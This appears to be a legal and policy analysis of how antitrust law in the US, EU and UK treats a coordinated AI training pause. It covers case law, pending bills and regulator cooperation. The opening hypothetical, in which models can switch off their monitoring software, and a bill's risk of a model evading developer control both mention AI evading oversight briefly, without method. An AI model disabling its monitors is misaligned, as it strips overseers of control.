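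Suppose three leading AI developers discover that their newest models can switch off the software that monitors them. They want to repair the flaw before training anything more capable, which would delay their next training runs by 60 days. The delay could come about in three ways:

- The companies agree on it privately.
- The companies agree on it and a safety regulator approves.
- The regulator orders each company to delay.

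The private agreement creates no conflict between authorities, because no safety regulator has made a decision. Competition law applies as usual. After the *Professional Engineers* ruling, the companies could not rely on safety as a defence in an American court.

### When US regulation displaces antitrust law

Congress can expressly exempt conduct from antitrust law, as the Schiff-Banks bill would. If Congress has created a regulator without mentioning antitrust law, a company can argue that the regulation implicitly displaces antitrust law. Judges seldom accept this argument, because they don't lightly assume that Congress has partly repealed one law by passing another.

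Investment banks won with this argument in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007). Sixty investors had accused ten banks of agreeing on unfair terms for selling new technology shares. Buyers allegedly had to promise to buy more shares later at higher prices, pay unusually large commissions or take less attractive shares as well. The Supreme Court rejected the lawsuit because it found securities law and antitrust law "clearly incompatible" in this setting. It relied on four considerations:

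1. The regulator had legal authority to supervise the conduct.
2. The regulator had used that authority.
3. Applying both laws risked giving the banks conflicting instructions.
4. The conduct lay at the centre of the activity that the regulator oversaw.

The Securities and Exchange Commission also disapproved of much of the alleged conduct. But lawful and unlawful share sales were hard to tell apart, and the Court feared that judges and juries would reach conflicting decisions about similar conduct. Banks might then avoid cooperation that the Commission wanted to allow.

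If CAISSI, the US safety body, had approved the 60-day delay in December 2026, the companies would have failed on the first two considerations, because CAISSI had no legal authority over training. They would also have struggled to show a conflict, since they could have complied with antitrust law by not making the agreement, and CAISSI could not have penalised them for that.

The companies' case for displacing antitrust law would be stronger if Congress gave a regulator power to approve joint delays. Even then, a court might hesitate the first time, because a new regulator would have no record of using that power. The Court in *Credit Suisse* also noted that the securities regulator had to take competition into account when it made policy. A duty for an AI safety regulator to consult the FTC could therefore protect the companies as well as competition, because a court might be more willing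 to leave the matter to a regulator that had considered both safety and competition.

However, a regulator that must consult competition authorities can still reject their advice. When two Philadelphia banks sought to merge in the early 1960s, the federal official who regulated them had to obtain reports on competition from other agencies, including the Justice Department, before deciding. The reports were unfavourable, but the official approved the merger. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the merger was still unlawful. Congress had required the banks to get approval, but it had not made approval a defence to an antitrust case.

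### Savings clauses and orders

Congress can rule out the *Credit Suisse* argument with a savings clause, a provision that preserves another law. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 has a strong one, under which nothing in the Act is to "modify, impair, or supersede" the antitrust laws.

The Supreme Court applied that clause in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). The Act required Verizon, which owned New York's local telephone network, to share it with competitors. A law firm that was a customer of one competitor claimed that Verizon was filling competitors' orders badly to win their customers. The Court held that the clause prevented the Act from giving Verizon antitrust immunity, but that the Act also created no new antitrust duties. Existing antitrust law rarely required Verizon to help its rivals. The Court saw little reason to extend that law when regulators were already dealing with the problem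 and had made Verizon pay $3 million to the government and $10 million to competitors.

If an AI safety law contained a similar clause, the three companies could not argue that the regulator's approval displaced antitrust law. The rest of *Trinko* would not help them much. Antitrust law has long forbidden rivals to agree to limit output, so a court would not have to extend the law to cover their agreement. And the telephone regulators in *Trinko* were there partly to protect competition, whereas an AI safety regulator exists to prevent disasters.

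A government order is different because section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), the Supreme Court rejected landlords' argument that the California city's rent controls were unlawful price-fixing, because the city had imposed the limits by itself and landlords who obeyed them had not agreed on anything. Felstead expects much the same result if a statute required AI developers to stop at certain capability thresholds. A savings clause in the statute would not change this, since the companies would not need an exemption.

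The protection covers only what the regulator ordered. If the order lasts 60 days and the companies agree to wait 75, they are not protected for the last 15. If they began a private pause and then asked for an order, their request would be protected as lobbying, but their pause before the order would not be protected.

### Conduct supervised by a state

State governments can shield companies from federal antitrust law in a way that federal agencies cannot. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that limited raisin sales to support prices, because Congress had not meant the Sherman Act to restrain the states themselves. Under *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), private companies can rely on this rule only if the state has clearly adopted a policy of replacing competition and actively supervises what the companies do.

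The Court explained what active supervision requires in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). A state board made up mostly of practising dentists had told people who weren't dentists to stop selling teeth whitening. The board lost because no neutral state official had reviewed its decision. A supervisor must examine the substance of a decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not compete in the affected market.

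California could therefore pass a law allowing AI developers to jointly delay training under a state agency's supervision. Agency staff would need to verify the flaw that prompted the delay, decide whether 60 days was reasonable, and be able to end the delay on day 20 if the companies had fixed the flaw by then. The governor's endorsement would not be enough. The companies might still face claims under other states' antitrust laws, because the rule concerns only federal law.

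### The three bills in Congress

In July 2026 the House of Representatives sent bills on AI safety and antitrust to different committees. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* shows that the safety bill, H.R. 9925, went to the committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. According to Policy Soup's *H.R. 9914*, a bill on how antitrust laws apply to sharing information about frontier model risks went to the Judiciary Committee. This division may help explain why the FRONTIER Act's drafters avoided the question of which authority prevails.

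The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have extended the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, including its antitrust protection, through fiscal 2035, ArcaMax reported. The sponsors then cut the cybersecurity provisions, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no clause on federal antitrust law. It lets states keep enforcing general laws that don't target AI developers, which would include their antitrust laws. Before making an emergency finding, the Commerce Secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security, but not the FTC or the Justice Department. The attorney general would enforce the orders and could see the developers' audit reports, so the Justice Department would know about a pause, but nobody would have to consult its antitrust lawyers. The only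 competition study the bill requires is about the market for independent safety assessors.

The bill would let the secretary suspend the development of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will evade its developer's control and contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The flaw in the example might qualify if the models were capable enough.

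A 60-day delay would take two orders. The secretary could first issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, but it would lapse after 45 days at most. To extend the delay to 60 days, the secretary would have to issue a final order, with written reasons, before the provisional order lapsed. A final order lasts up to 90 days and the secretary can renew it. A company could ask for a hearing within 10 days of receiving the provisional order, and would be entitled to a decision within 30 days of asking.

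The orders would not reproduce the pause that the companies had in mind:

- **Who has to wait.** The secretary would need to find a danger in each company's own work. If only two of the companies had the flaw, the third could go on training and take the lead.
- **When the wait ends.** The secretary would have to lift an order once the danger had passed. A company that finished its repair on day 50 could resume then, while the others kept working on theirs.
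- **Which models count.** The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A company could argue that a model it had not begun to train was outside the definition. The secretary could reply that an order also covers modified versions of an existing model and new models trained largely on its outputs.

These limits make the order less harmful to competition than the private agreement, under which all three companies would have waited the full 60 days. They also make the order less useful to companies that mainly fear losing ground to each other. If the company that finished on day 50 promised the others that it would wait until day 60, the promise would be the kind of agreement antitrust law forbids.

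The July text has no procedure for approving a voluntary pause. It also makes emergency orders the only way federal officials, including the president, can limit a model's development because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A court might read this as preventing the president from approving a pause under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to approve voluntary agreements between companies. The companies could answer that they, not the officials, would be limiting development under such an agreement. As written, the bill would help with an order but leave an approved pause as risky as before, or riskier.

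The bill's text may change. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three main proposals before Congress in early December would override stronger state laws, whereas the July text would have barred new state obligations on transparency, auditing and incident reporting.

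The MONITOR Act, which Senator Schiff introduced on 3 December (Targeted News Service), would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Approving a model would not amount to approving an agreement between companies. If the regulator took 60 days to review each of the three models, the companies would release them later without having agreed on anything, but they could keep training during the review. If the companies privately agreed to submit their models 60 days late, the regulator's approval of the models would not excuse the agreement. A savings clause would remove any doubt about that. Without one, the companies could try the *Credit Suisse* argument, but they would have to explain how a power over releases covered an agreement about training.

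The SAFE AI Act could come closest to ordering the pause in the example, because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. A general limit could apply to all three companies at once, including one whose own model was sound. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also describes emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The bill's House sponsors call it a floor for state protections, so states could add stronger rules. The announcement does not mention antitrust law or consultation with the FTC or the Justice Department. The bill was still a discussion draft open for comment in early December, so its sponsors had time to add provisions on both.

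None of the three bills would clearly protect the private agreement. Only the Schiff-Banks proposal would, if the companies could prove that safety was their exclusive purpose. According to GovInfo, the government's publications service, the two senators submitted it as an amendment to the annual defence bill and it "was ordered to lie on the table", which means senators could take it up later. The amendment borrows its definition of antitrust laws from the 2015 cyber law. That definition includes state antitrust laws to the extent that they are consistent with the federal ones, so the exemption would also stop most state lawsuits.

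### Compulsion and encouragement in EU law

In *Commission and France v Ladbroke Racing*, a 1997 case about French horse-race betting, the EU's Court of Justice held that companies break EU competition rules only by what they do on their own initiative. Companies are not responsible if the law requires the conduct or leaves no room for competition at all, but they are if the law merely encourages the conduct or makes it easier.

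A regulator's approval may not protect a company from competition law. Deutsche Telekom charged competitors so much to use its network that they could not profitably match its prices to households. The European Commission fined it €12.6 million in 2003, even though the German telecoms regulator had reviewed its charges, and the Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2010. Deutsche Telekom was liable because it could have raised its household prices within the regulator's limits.

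The three AI companies would be in a similar position if the AI Office only told them it welcomed their agreement. They could ask for a lower fine because an authority had encouraged them, but they would still have broken the law unless they met the conditions for an exception.

The AI Act offers a more formal kind of approval. When the Commission has serious concerns about a general-purpose model, the provider can offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make them binding. The three companies might each offer a 60-day delay. There would be no agreement to punish if each had decided alone, but if they had settled the offers among themselves, a competition authority could treat those discussions as the offence, even though the commitments were now binding.

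The Commission could remove most of this risk by using its competition powers at the same time. Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003 allows it to declare, in the public interest, that the ban on anticompetitive agreements does not apply to a given agreement. National competition authorities and courts must not contradict such a decision. The Commission has almost never used this power, but it suits a case where the AI Office has technical evidence for a pause and DG COMP is satisfied that the companies have restricted competition no more than necessary.

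An order would protect the companies better, but it is not clear that the Commission could give one. Under the AI Act it can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the Act does not list delaying training among these measures. The Commission would have to argue that delaying the next model would reduce the risk from the current one. That is plausible if the new model would inherit the flaw, but otherwise hard to defend.

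An order from a single member state would give weaker protection, because EU competition law ranks above national law. Italy once required its match manufacturers to belong to a consortium that divided production among them. In *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003), the Court held that the Italian competition authority had to disregard that law if it conflicted with EU competition rules. The authority could not punish the manufacturers for having obeyed the law, but it could punish them if they continued after its decision became final. If Germany ordered the three companies to pause, they would probably be safe from punishment until a competition authority set the order aside.

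American judges have to infer from a statute's structure whether it displaces antitrust law. EU lawmakers gave a clearer indication by writing, in an introductory passage of the AI Act, that the Act should not affect practices that competition law prohibits. The passage is not binding, but it would make it hard for a company to argue that the Act implicitly created an exemption from competition law.

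### When both laws forbid the same conduct

Authorities can also conflict when they agree that a company has done wrong, because each may want to punish it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids trying or punishing anyone twice for the same offence, and the Court of Justice has applied this rule to large administrative fines.

The leading case, *bpost* (C-117/20), arose after the Belgian postal company bpost changed its discounts in 2010. Firms collecting mail from several senders could no longer add the volumes together to earn a larger discount. The postal regulator fined bpost €2.3 million in 2011 for discrimination. The Belgian competition authority took that fine into account when it fined bpost about €37.4 million in 2012 for abusing its dominant position. A Belgian court later annulled the regulator's fine, and bpost argued that the competition authority could not pursue it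 again over the same discounts.

The Court ruled in March 2022 that what matters is whether the facts are the same, even if the two laws protect different interests. Two sets of proceedings over the same facts therefore limit the company's rights. But the authorities can justify them if:

- each set of proceedings has a basis in law, and the two laws pursue different legitimate aims
- clear and precise rules let companies predict which conduct could lead to both, and provide for the authorities to coordinate
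- the authorities conduct the proceedings in a coordinated way and close together in time
- the penalties, taken together, are no heavier than the offence deserves.

Suppose the three AI companies also agreed to conceal the monitoring flaw from the AI Office. This might both breach the AI Act and restrict competition on safety. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fines would be €600 million under the AI Act and €2 billion under competition law. The *bpost* judgment would not necessarily prevent the Commission from imposing both, but the Commission would have to take the first fine into account when setting the second.

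The companies' best argument would be that there were no clear rules for coordinating the two cases. The AI Act requires national authorities to consider earlier fines for the same conduct under other laws, but it has no procedure for running an AI case alongside a competition case. The duty to consult from *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* might fill part of this gap when separate authorities run the cases. The Commission could strengthen its position by publishing a procedure for its own departments before such a conflict arises.

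*bpost* does not help a company that faces contradictory orders. The most developed procedure for that problem in the three jurisdictions comes from British merger control.

### How British ministers can overrule the CMA

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers examine acquisitions that may threaten national security, and impose conditions on or block them. Buyers must notify the government in advance of many deals in AI and other sensitive sectors. The CMA reviews some of the same deals for their effect on competition.

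The two reviews can lead to opposite results. If an American cloud company buys a British AI developer, the CMA may want the merged company to license the developer's model to two competitors, so that customers still have a choice. Ministers may want as few people as possible to have the model, to reduce the risk that a hostile state steals it.

Section 31 of the Act lets ministers overrule the CMA once they have made a final order about a deal or formally cleared it. They can direct the CMA to take, or not take, any action in its merger review of that deal, if they reasonably consider the direction necessary and proportionate to deal with a risk to national security. They must consult the CMA first. In the example, ministers could tell the CMA not to require the licences.

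*MoU between Cabinet Office and the CMA* (2026), published on 26 March, sets out the procedure for avoiding such a direction. The Cabinet Office's Investment Security Unit runs the security reviews, and the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a government minister, makes the decisions. The memorandum replaced one with a former business department, which had handed over the unit in February 2023. Updating the agreement took three years, although it is not legally binding and needed no vote in Parliament.

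The officials promise to try to tell each other when their reviews begin, when deadlines fall and when they expect to decide. The CMA also reports when it finds possible competition concerns or moves to an in-depth investigation. Neither side relies on the other to discover deals, so a missed message should not let a merger escape review.

The rules on sharing information favour the security side. The CMA has a legal duty to supply any information or other help the minister reasonably requires, and the unit aims to allow it at least five working days. The minister may share information with the CMA but has no matching duty, and may withhold it for reasons of national security. The CMA needs the minister's agreement to use the information it receives for another purpose.

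Each side will contact the other before imposing a remedy and consider its views. If the remedies look likely to conflict, the dispute goes to middle-ranking officials and then, if necessary, to more senior ones. In an in-depth CMA case, the second stage includes the independent group that decides the case. The unit can also ask the buyer to agree to extra time so that the two sides can design their remedies together, but the buyer may refuse, or the security risk may be too urgent to allow a delay.

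The minister must decide on national security grounds alone, but competition can still matter when several remedies would deal with the risk. If the model would be as safe with two carefully vetted licensees as with none, the minister may consider the CMA's view that licensing would be better for customers. If only a complete ban on licensing would be safe, the CMA's view cannot change the decision.

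### Using the memorandum as a model for AI safety

This arrangement would be a good starting point for AI safety because Parliament has already decided which authority has the final word, so officials don't have to argue about it during a case. That authority must also meet a legal test and hear the other side before it uses its power. An informal forum such as the DRCF has no equivalent rules.

But section 31 applies only to mergers. The 60-day delay is an agreement between companies that remain independent, so ministers could not use the section to stop a CMA investigation of it. Extending the power to agreements would solve only part of the problem, because private claimants can seek damages for an anticompetitive agreement under British law, and a direction to the CMA would not bind them. To prevent those claims, Parliament would have to protect the agreement itself.

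The authorities also differ from those in the memorandum. An elected minister, supported by a government department, makes the security decision under an Act of Parliament. The AI Security Institute could only advise a minister, which would at least keep it out of enforcement. But if the CMA had to give its files to the minister's safety advisers, companies might fear that the advisers would also pass information to the CMA, and become less willing to let the Institute test their models.

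Giving safety priority over competition may be harder to justify than giving national security priority. The 2021 Act applies to one deal at a time, whereas a pause by three leading developers could affect most of the market. Some AI risks, such as help with biological weapons, are plainly matters of national security, but a power to override competition law should probably not extend to those that are not, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice. Parliament could copy the test of necessity and proportionality, and add a time limit so that a 60-day pause could not become permanent.

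Under existing British law, ministers could make the approved pause in the example lawful by excluding it from the Competition Act, if the reasons were exceptional and compelling. The Act also excludes agreements that companies make to comply with a legal requirement. An order to delay training would count as a legal requirement if Parliament gave someone the power to issue it, but nobody had that power in December 2026.

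The exclusion for legal requirements does not generally cover requirements under American law. If the US government ordered a pause, the companies' best defence in the UK and EU would be that each had obeyed separately, without agreeing anything with the others. They should avoid signing a joint agreement to carry out the order, because it might break UK or EU competition law even if it caused no problem in the US.

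The following table compares the three versions of the 60-day delay as the law stood in early December 2026.

| | Private agreement | Agreement with a regulator's approval | Regulator's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | **Settled:** antitrust law applies. **Inference:** a court might find the delay automatically illegal. | **Settled:** informal approval is no defence. **Inference:** a law allowing a regulator to approve delays might displace antitrust law, unless it had a savings clause. | **Settled:** obeying a government order is not an agreement. **Inference:** orders under the FRONTIER Act or SAFE AI Act would protect the companies, if Congress passed either. |
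| **European Union** | **Settled:** the ban on anticompetitive agreements applies, with possible exceptions. **Inference:** the companies would struggle to qualify for one. | **Settled:** companies remain responsible if they had a choice. **Inference:** the Commission could protect them with a decision under Article 10. | **Settled:** companies are not responsible for conduct that the law compels. **Inference:** the AI Act may not allow an order to delay training. |
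| **United Kingdom** | **Settled:** the Competition Act applies, with possible exceptions. **Inference:** the companies would struggle to qualify for one. | **Settled:** the AI Security Institute's approval has no legal effect, but ministers can exclude an agreement. **Inference:** a safety pause could meet the test for exclusion. | **Settled:** the Competition Act excludes agreements made to comply with a legal requirement. **Inference:** a new power to order delays would bring the companies within that exclusion. |

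## What cooperation between the authorities has changed so far

No authority is known to have faced a conflict as sharp as the 60-day delay. The best evidence on whether cooperation works comes from Britain, and it concerns privacy, advertising and advice to start-ups. Regulators who cooperate publish many joint statements. These can help companies, but each regulator might have taken the same decisions without them. Four tests are harder to pass:

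1. Did an authority or a company change a decision because of the cooperation?
2. Did confidential information pass between the authorities?
3. Did an AI safety body take part?
4. What happened when the authorities disagreed?

### Google's plan to remove third-party cookies

The best-documented case is the joint work of the CMA and the ICO on Google's Privacy Sandbox, the plan to remove third-party cookies from the Chrome browser. These are small pieces of data that a company other than the website's owner stores in a visitor's browser. An advertising company with cookies on a shoe shop's site and a news site can recognise the same person on both, and show them advertisements on the news site for shoes they looked at earlier. Google proposed to replace these cookies with tools built into Chrome, so that companies could target advertisements without following people from site to site.

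The ICO had thought since the project began in 2019 that blocking the cookies would be good for consumers. The CMA worried about competition. News sites and independent advertising companies relied on the cookies, whereas Google could still learn a lot about people from their use of its own services. Google would also control the replacement tools and could design them to favour its own advertising business.

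According to the CMA's *Decision to accept commitments offered by Google* (2022), the two regulators discussed the plan through the DRCF before the CMA opened an investigation in January 2021. The forum deserves little credit for starting the case, because advertising companies and others had complained to the CMA the previous autumn. But the regulators then worked on it together and held joint meetings with Google and other companies.

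In February 2022 the CMA closed the investigation in return for legally binding commitments, which were due to last six years. It made no finding that Google had broken the law. Among other things, Google promised to:

- judge its designs by their effects on privacy, competition, publishers' income and users' control over their data
- involve the CMA and the ICO in developing the tools, and publish test results
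- avoid favouring its own advertising business, and limit how that business combined personal data
- wait at least 60 days before removing the cookies, so that the CMA could resume its investigation if it still had concerns.

The CMA provided the legal powers, and the ICO provided expertise on privacy. If Google broke a commitment, the CMA could reopen the case or ask a court to enforce the commitment. In November 2021 the ICO published its expectations for new forms of online advertising, but it did not rule on whether Google's individual tools met them. The ICO (2022) welcomed the commitments because they obliged Google to consider privacy and competition together.

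In July 2024 Google announced that it would keep the cookies after all and ask Chrome users to choose whether to restrict them. The ICO (2024) said it was "disappointed". The CMA still had competition concerns, because restricting the cookies would cut users off from Google's rivals but not from Google. According to RTÉ, the CMA said it would examine the new plan closely with the ICO. That November the CMA (2024) reported that Google was keeping its commitments and working with both regulators.

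In April 2025, Google also dropped the choice screen, and then asked the CMA to release it from the commitments. All 15 organisations that responded to the CMA's consultation objected, several of them because Google could revive its plan later. The CMA (2025) released Google in October anyway, because its concerns had depended on a plan Google had abandoned. The CMA noted that it could fine a company for giving it false information, and could open a new case if Google changed its mind. The same day, Google announced that it was retiring several of the replacement tools.

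### The cookie case and the four tests

Google did change its conduct. It accepted outside scrutiny of a product it was still designing, and in April 2024 it postponed the removal of the cookies, partly to give the CMA time to examine test results. It is less clear why Google eventually abandoned the plan. The CMA's analysis of the tests suggested that publishers would earn materially less with the new tools than with cookies, and fewer than a fifth of websites had adopted one of the main tools. Google might have made the same decision without the commitments.

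Most of the pressure on Google came from powers the CMA could have used without the ICO. Cooperation added a requirement that Google take privacy into account and gave the ICO a formal role while the tools were still in development. This made the CMA less likely to protect rival advertisers with a remedy that broke data protection law.

The ICO probably received some confidential information, since its staff attended meetings with the companies. The CMA also used its legal powers to obtain documents, but outsiders can't tell how many of them the ICO saw. No AI safety body took part, and the AI Security Institute did not exist until the commitments were nearly two years old.

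The case is least informative about how the regulators would handle a disagreement. Google's retreat removed the CMA's concern and disappointed the ICO, but neither regulator had to overrule the other because Google made the choice itself. The law also favoured competition when the case closed. The CMA could release Google from its commitments once it had reasonable grounds to believe that its competition concerns had gone, and the loss of a privacy improvement was not one of those concerns. The ICO's formal role under the commitments therefore ended when the CMA's case did.

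### Why this is not a case about AI safety

Google cited a real public benefit to justify a change that could have hurt its competitors, as an AI developer might cite safety. But Google had reason to listen to the ICO in any case, because the ICO is a regulator with its own statute and powers, whereas an AI developer can ignore the AI Security Institute without breaking the law.

The regulators could also take their time, because online tracking causes harm gradually and people had lived with it for years. The CMA released Google from its commitments four years and nine months after opening the investigation, and nearly all Chrome users kept their existing cookie settings throughout. A safety body could not leave things unchanged for that long if a new model could help people make biological weapons.

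The remedy also depended on openness. Google published test results and restricted third-party cookies for 1% of Chrome users to measure the effects. An AI developer cannot test a dangerous capability on the public in this way, and publishing detailed results might help attackers.

The commitments might still be a useful example, because they gave the ICO a role in Google's design process that no statute had given it. Google agreed to this role, and the CMA could enforce the agreement. If the CMA investigated a developer that had refused on safety grounds to supply a model to rivals, it could perhaps accept a commitment to let the AI Security Institute test the developer's safety claim. The developer could not then withdraw the Institute's access at will. This would work only if the CMA had a competition concern, and only while that concern lasted.

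### The House of Lords on the forum's powers

In March 2019, before the DRCF existed, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee proposed a new Digital Authority to coordinate digital regulators, according to the House of Lords Library (2022). In a follow-up report in December 2021, the committee called the DRCF "a small step", as UK Parliament's *Digital regulation still not joined-up and effective enough* (2021) records. The committee wanted Parliament to turn the forum into a Digital Regulation Board with an independent chair and power to resolve conflicts between its members. The members would have legal duties to consult and cooperate with each other.

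The committee also wanted the forum to admit more bodies. Under its proposal, statutory regulators with digital expertise could become full members, while non-statutory regulators and advisory bodies could join work on their own subjects. The AI Security Institute, founded two years later, might have qualified for this partial membership.

The regulators agreed with some of this. In April 2021 the DRCF's three founding members had suggested that the government consider duties to consult and cooperate, but they did not ask for a board that could overrule them.

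Ministers rejected the board in March 2022, partly on the grounds that the government and Parliament should settle conflicts between regulators' remits. This is a serious objection, because officials who decided how much privacy to give up for more competition would be making a political choice. But Parliament can't rule on every case. When a statute leaves the balance open, regulators have to make these choices anyway, without the procedure the committee proposed.

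Ministers accepted that some cooperation needs legislation. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 requires the CMA to consult the ICO, Ofcom and the main financial regulators before using its digital markets powers in ways likely to seriously hamper their work. Parliament has therefore adopted part of the committee's plan through individual statutes. The Act does not require the CMA to consult the AI Security Institute.

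The government also pointed out in 2022 that the DRCF had inspired similar forums in Australia and the Netherlands. That suggests other governments liked the idea, but it doesn't show that the British forum had changed any decisions.

### The House of Lords on competition and AI safety

A later inquiry by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee dealt more directly with AI safety. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), draws on 41 expert witnesses and more than 900 pages of written evidence. The committee wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models, but thought the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. It recommended that the government make market competition an explicit aim of its AI policy.

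The committee was particularly worried about regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they are supposed to oversee. This can happen without corruption, for example when a government that lacks technical staff relies on experts from a few leading companies and then writes standards that are easier for those companies to meet than for newcomers. The committee recommended that officials measure how new policies and standards affect competition, publish proposed technical standards for comment, and have outsiders challenge their thinking.

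Some of the witnesses who gave these warnings had commercial interests at stake. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, warned against a "government-protected cartel". The witness who called for making competition an explicit policy aim was from Stability AI, which releases open models and would benefit from lighter rules on them. The committee partly addressed this concern by insisting that competition policy should not favour open models over closed ones.

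The committee also looked at conflicts of interest at the AI Security Institute. The Institute's chair had invested in AI companies before taking the job, and had agreed to sell holdings in those that built large models or safety tools for them. The committee did not suggest that the investments had influenced policy. It wanted people appointed to such posts to confirm publicly, within six months, that they had dealt with any conflicts.

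The government's reply in April 2024 promised little new. Donelan (2024), the technology secretary, left competition problems in AI mainly to the CMA and its forthcoming powers over digital markets, and cited the DRCF as evidence that regulators were already coordinating. Researchers joining the Institute had to declare conflicts of interest for the department to manage. The committee pressed for more action on competition, according to UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*.

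In a second letter, Donelan (2024) said that promoting competition was already a core aim of the government's plan for digital regulation, and that ministers would consider whether new AI laws would unduly reduce competition before making them. That promise did not cover the Institute's own tests, which are not laws but can still influence what the industry treats as safe. If the Institute designed a test that only a company with a very large security team could pass, nobody would have to ask the CMA how it would affect smaller developers.

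The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, was still asking for an explicit competition objective in November 2024, after a change of government. The House of Lords debate *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records her request.

### Results of the AI and Digital Hub

The AI and Digital Hub, the DRCF's year-long advice service for companies, produced clearer results than most joint projects, though on a small scale. *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (DRCF, 2025) reports that the Hub received 30 applications. Nine applicants got a full answer and 11 got partial help. The others did not meet the entry conditions, stopped responding or could not proceed for other reasons. The regulators published eight anonymised case studies.

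The Hub's regulators aimed to answer within eight weeks, but accepted applications took between 93 and 169 days. Every regulator involved had to approve each answer, and they had different approval procedures and views on how much risk to take. Some were still writing their own guidance on the subject. Companies also needed help to turn a general worry into a question that the regulators could answer.

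The Hub was also expensive, at £1,269,248 in total, or about £63,000 for each of the 20 companies it helped. A permanent service would cost less per company, because the total includes setting up the Hub, marketing it and paying for an outside evaluation.

The evaluators, the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services, found that the advice changed some business decisions. One company made the UK a priority market after receiving it. Another applicant said it would have launched in the UK without knowing which rules applied if it had not used the Hub. This evidence comes from companies that received free help, with no comparison group, but the effects are plausible for small firms that could not easily pay for lawyers in four fields.

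The regulators also benefited, as staff became more willing to show one another early drafts, which helped them find disagreements sooner. But the DRCF accepts that its answers were not yet fully unified. The Hub passes the first test for companies, but its published results don't show that any regulator changed an enforcement decision because of it.

AI safety questions would be harder for a service like this to handle. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw shortly before a release may need to know within days what it can lawfully tell its rivals. The Hub took more than three months to answer questions from companies that were mostly small, and none of its members was an AI safety body.

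### Who has signed agreements with whom

AI safety bodies have made agreements with one another, and so have competition authorities, but a limited search of published agreements found no memorandum between an AI safety body and a competition authority. The search did not cover the authorities in Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea individually, so one of them may have signed one, and an unpublished agreement could exist anywhere.

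| Agreement | AI safety body? | Competition authority? | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA and ICO memorandum, updated in 2021 | No | Yes | Cooperation on competition and data protection |
| UK and US safety institutes, April 2024 | Yes | No | A common approach to testing advanced models |
| EU, UK and US joint statement, July 2024 | No | Yes | Competition in generative AI |
| Cabinet Office and CMA memorandum, March 2026 | No | Yes | Mergers that raise national security concerns |
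| UK and Australian safety institutes, May 2026 | Yes | No | Sharing research and expertise on AI risks |

The agreements between safety bodies are mainly about science. Donelan described the agreement with the US as a way to build a common approach to safety testing. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes plans to share information about the most advanced models, work out good ways to test them and possibly exchange staff. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) also includes joint research, and notes that Australia was still setting up its institute when it signed. Neither government mentions competition in its account.

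Such agreements may improve the tests, but they give the British institute little protection in a political dispute. The 2024 agreement did not prevent the White House from asking American developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from the institute.

In July 2024 the European Commission, the CMA, the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement on competition in AI. They were concerned that a few companies might control essential inputs such as chips and data, that large technology companies might extend their existing power into AI, and that partnerships might let those large companies neutralise competitors. They also promised to look closely at any claim that making AI products work together would mean sacrificing privacy or security.

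That promise should have given them a reason to involve the safety bodies, which have the staff to test claims about security, but the statement included no arrangement for this. It was also not binding, and both American officials who signed it had left office by the end of January 2025. The European Commission did not report consulting a safety body about Google's security objections to opening Android in 2026.

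The AI Security Institute has no formal place in the DRCF, though members could invite it to work on a project. The forum's four members run its main AI projects, including the paper on AI agents. Officials may well talk informally, since the Institute and the regulators are all part of the British state and study many of the same products. But no published CMA decision is known to have relied on the Institute's tests, and the Institute is not known to have changed a test on the CMA's advice.
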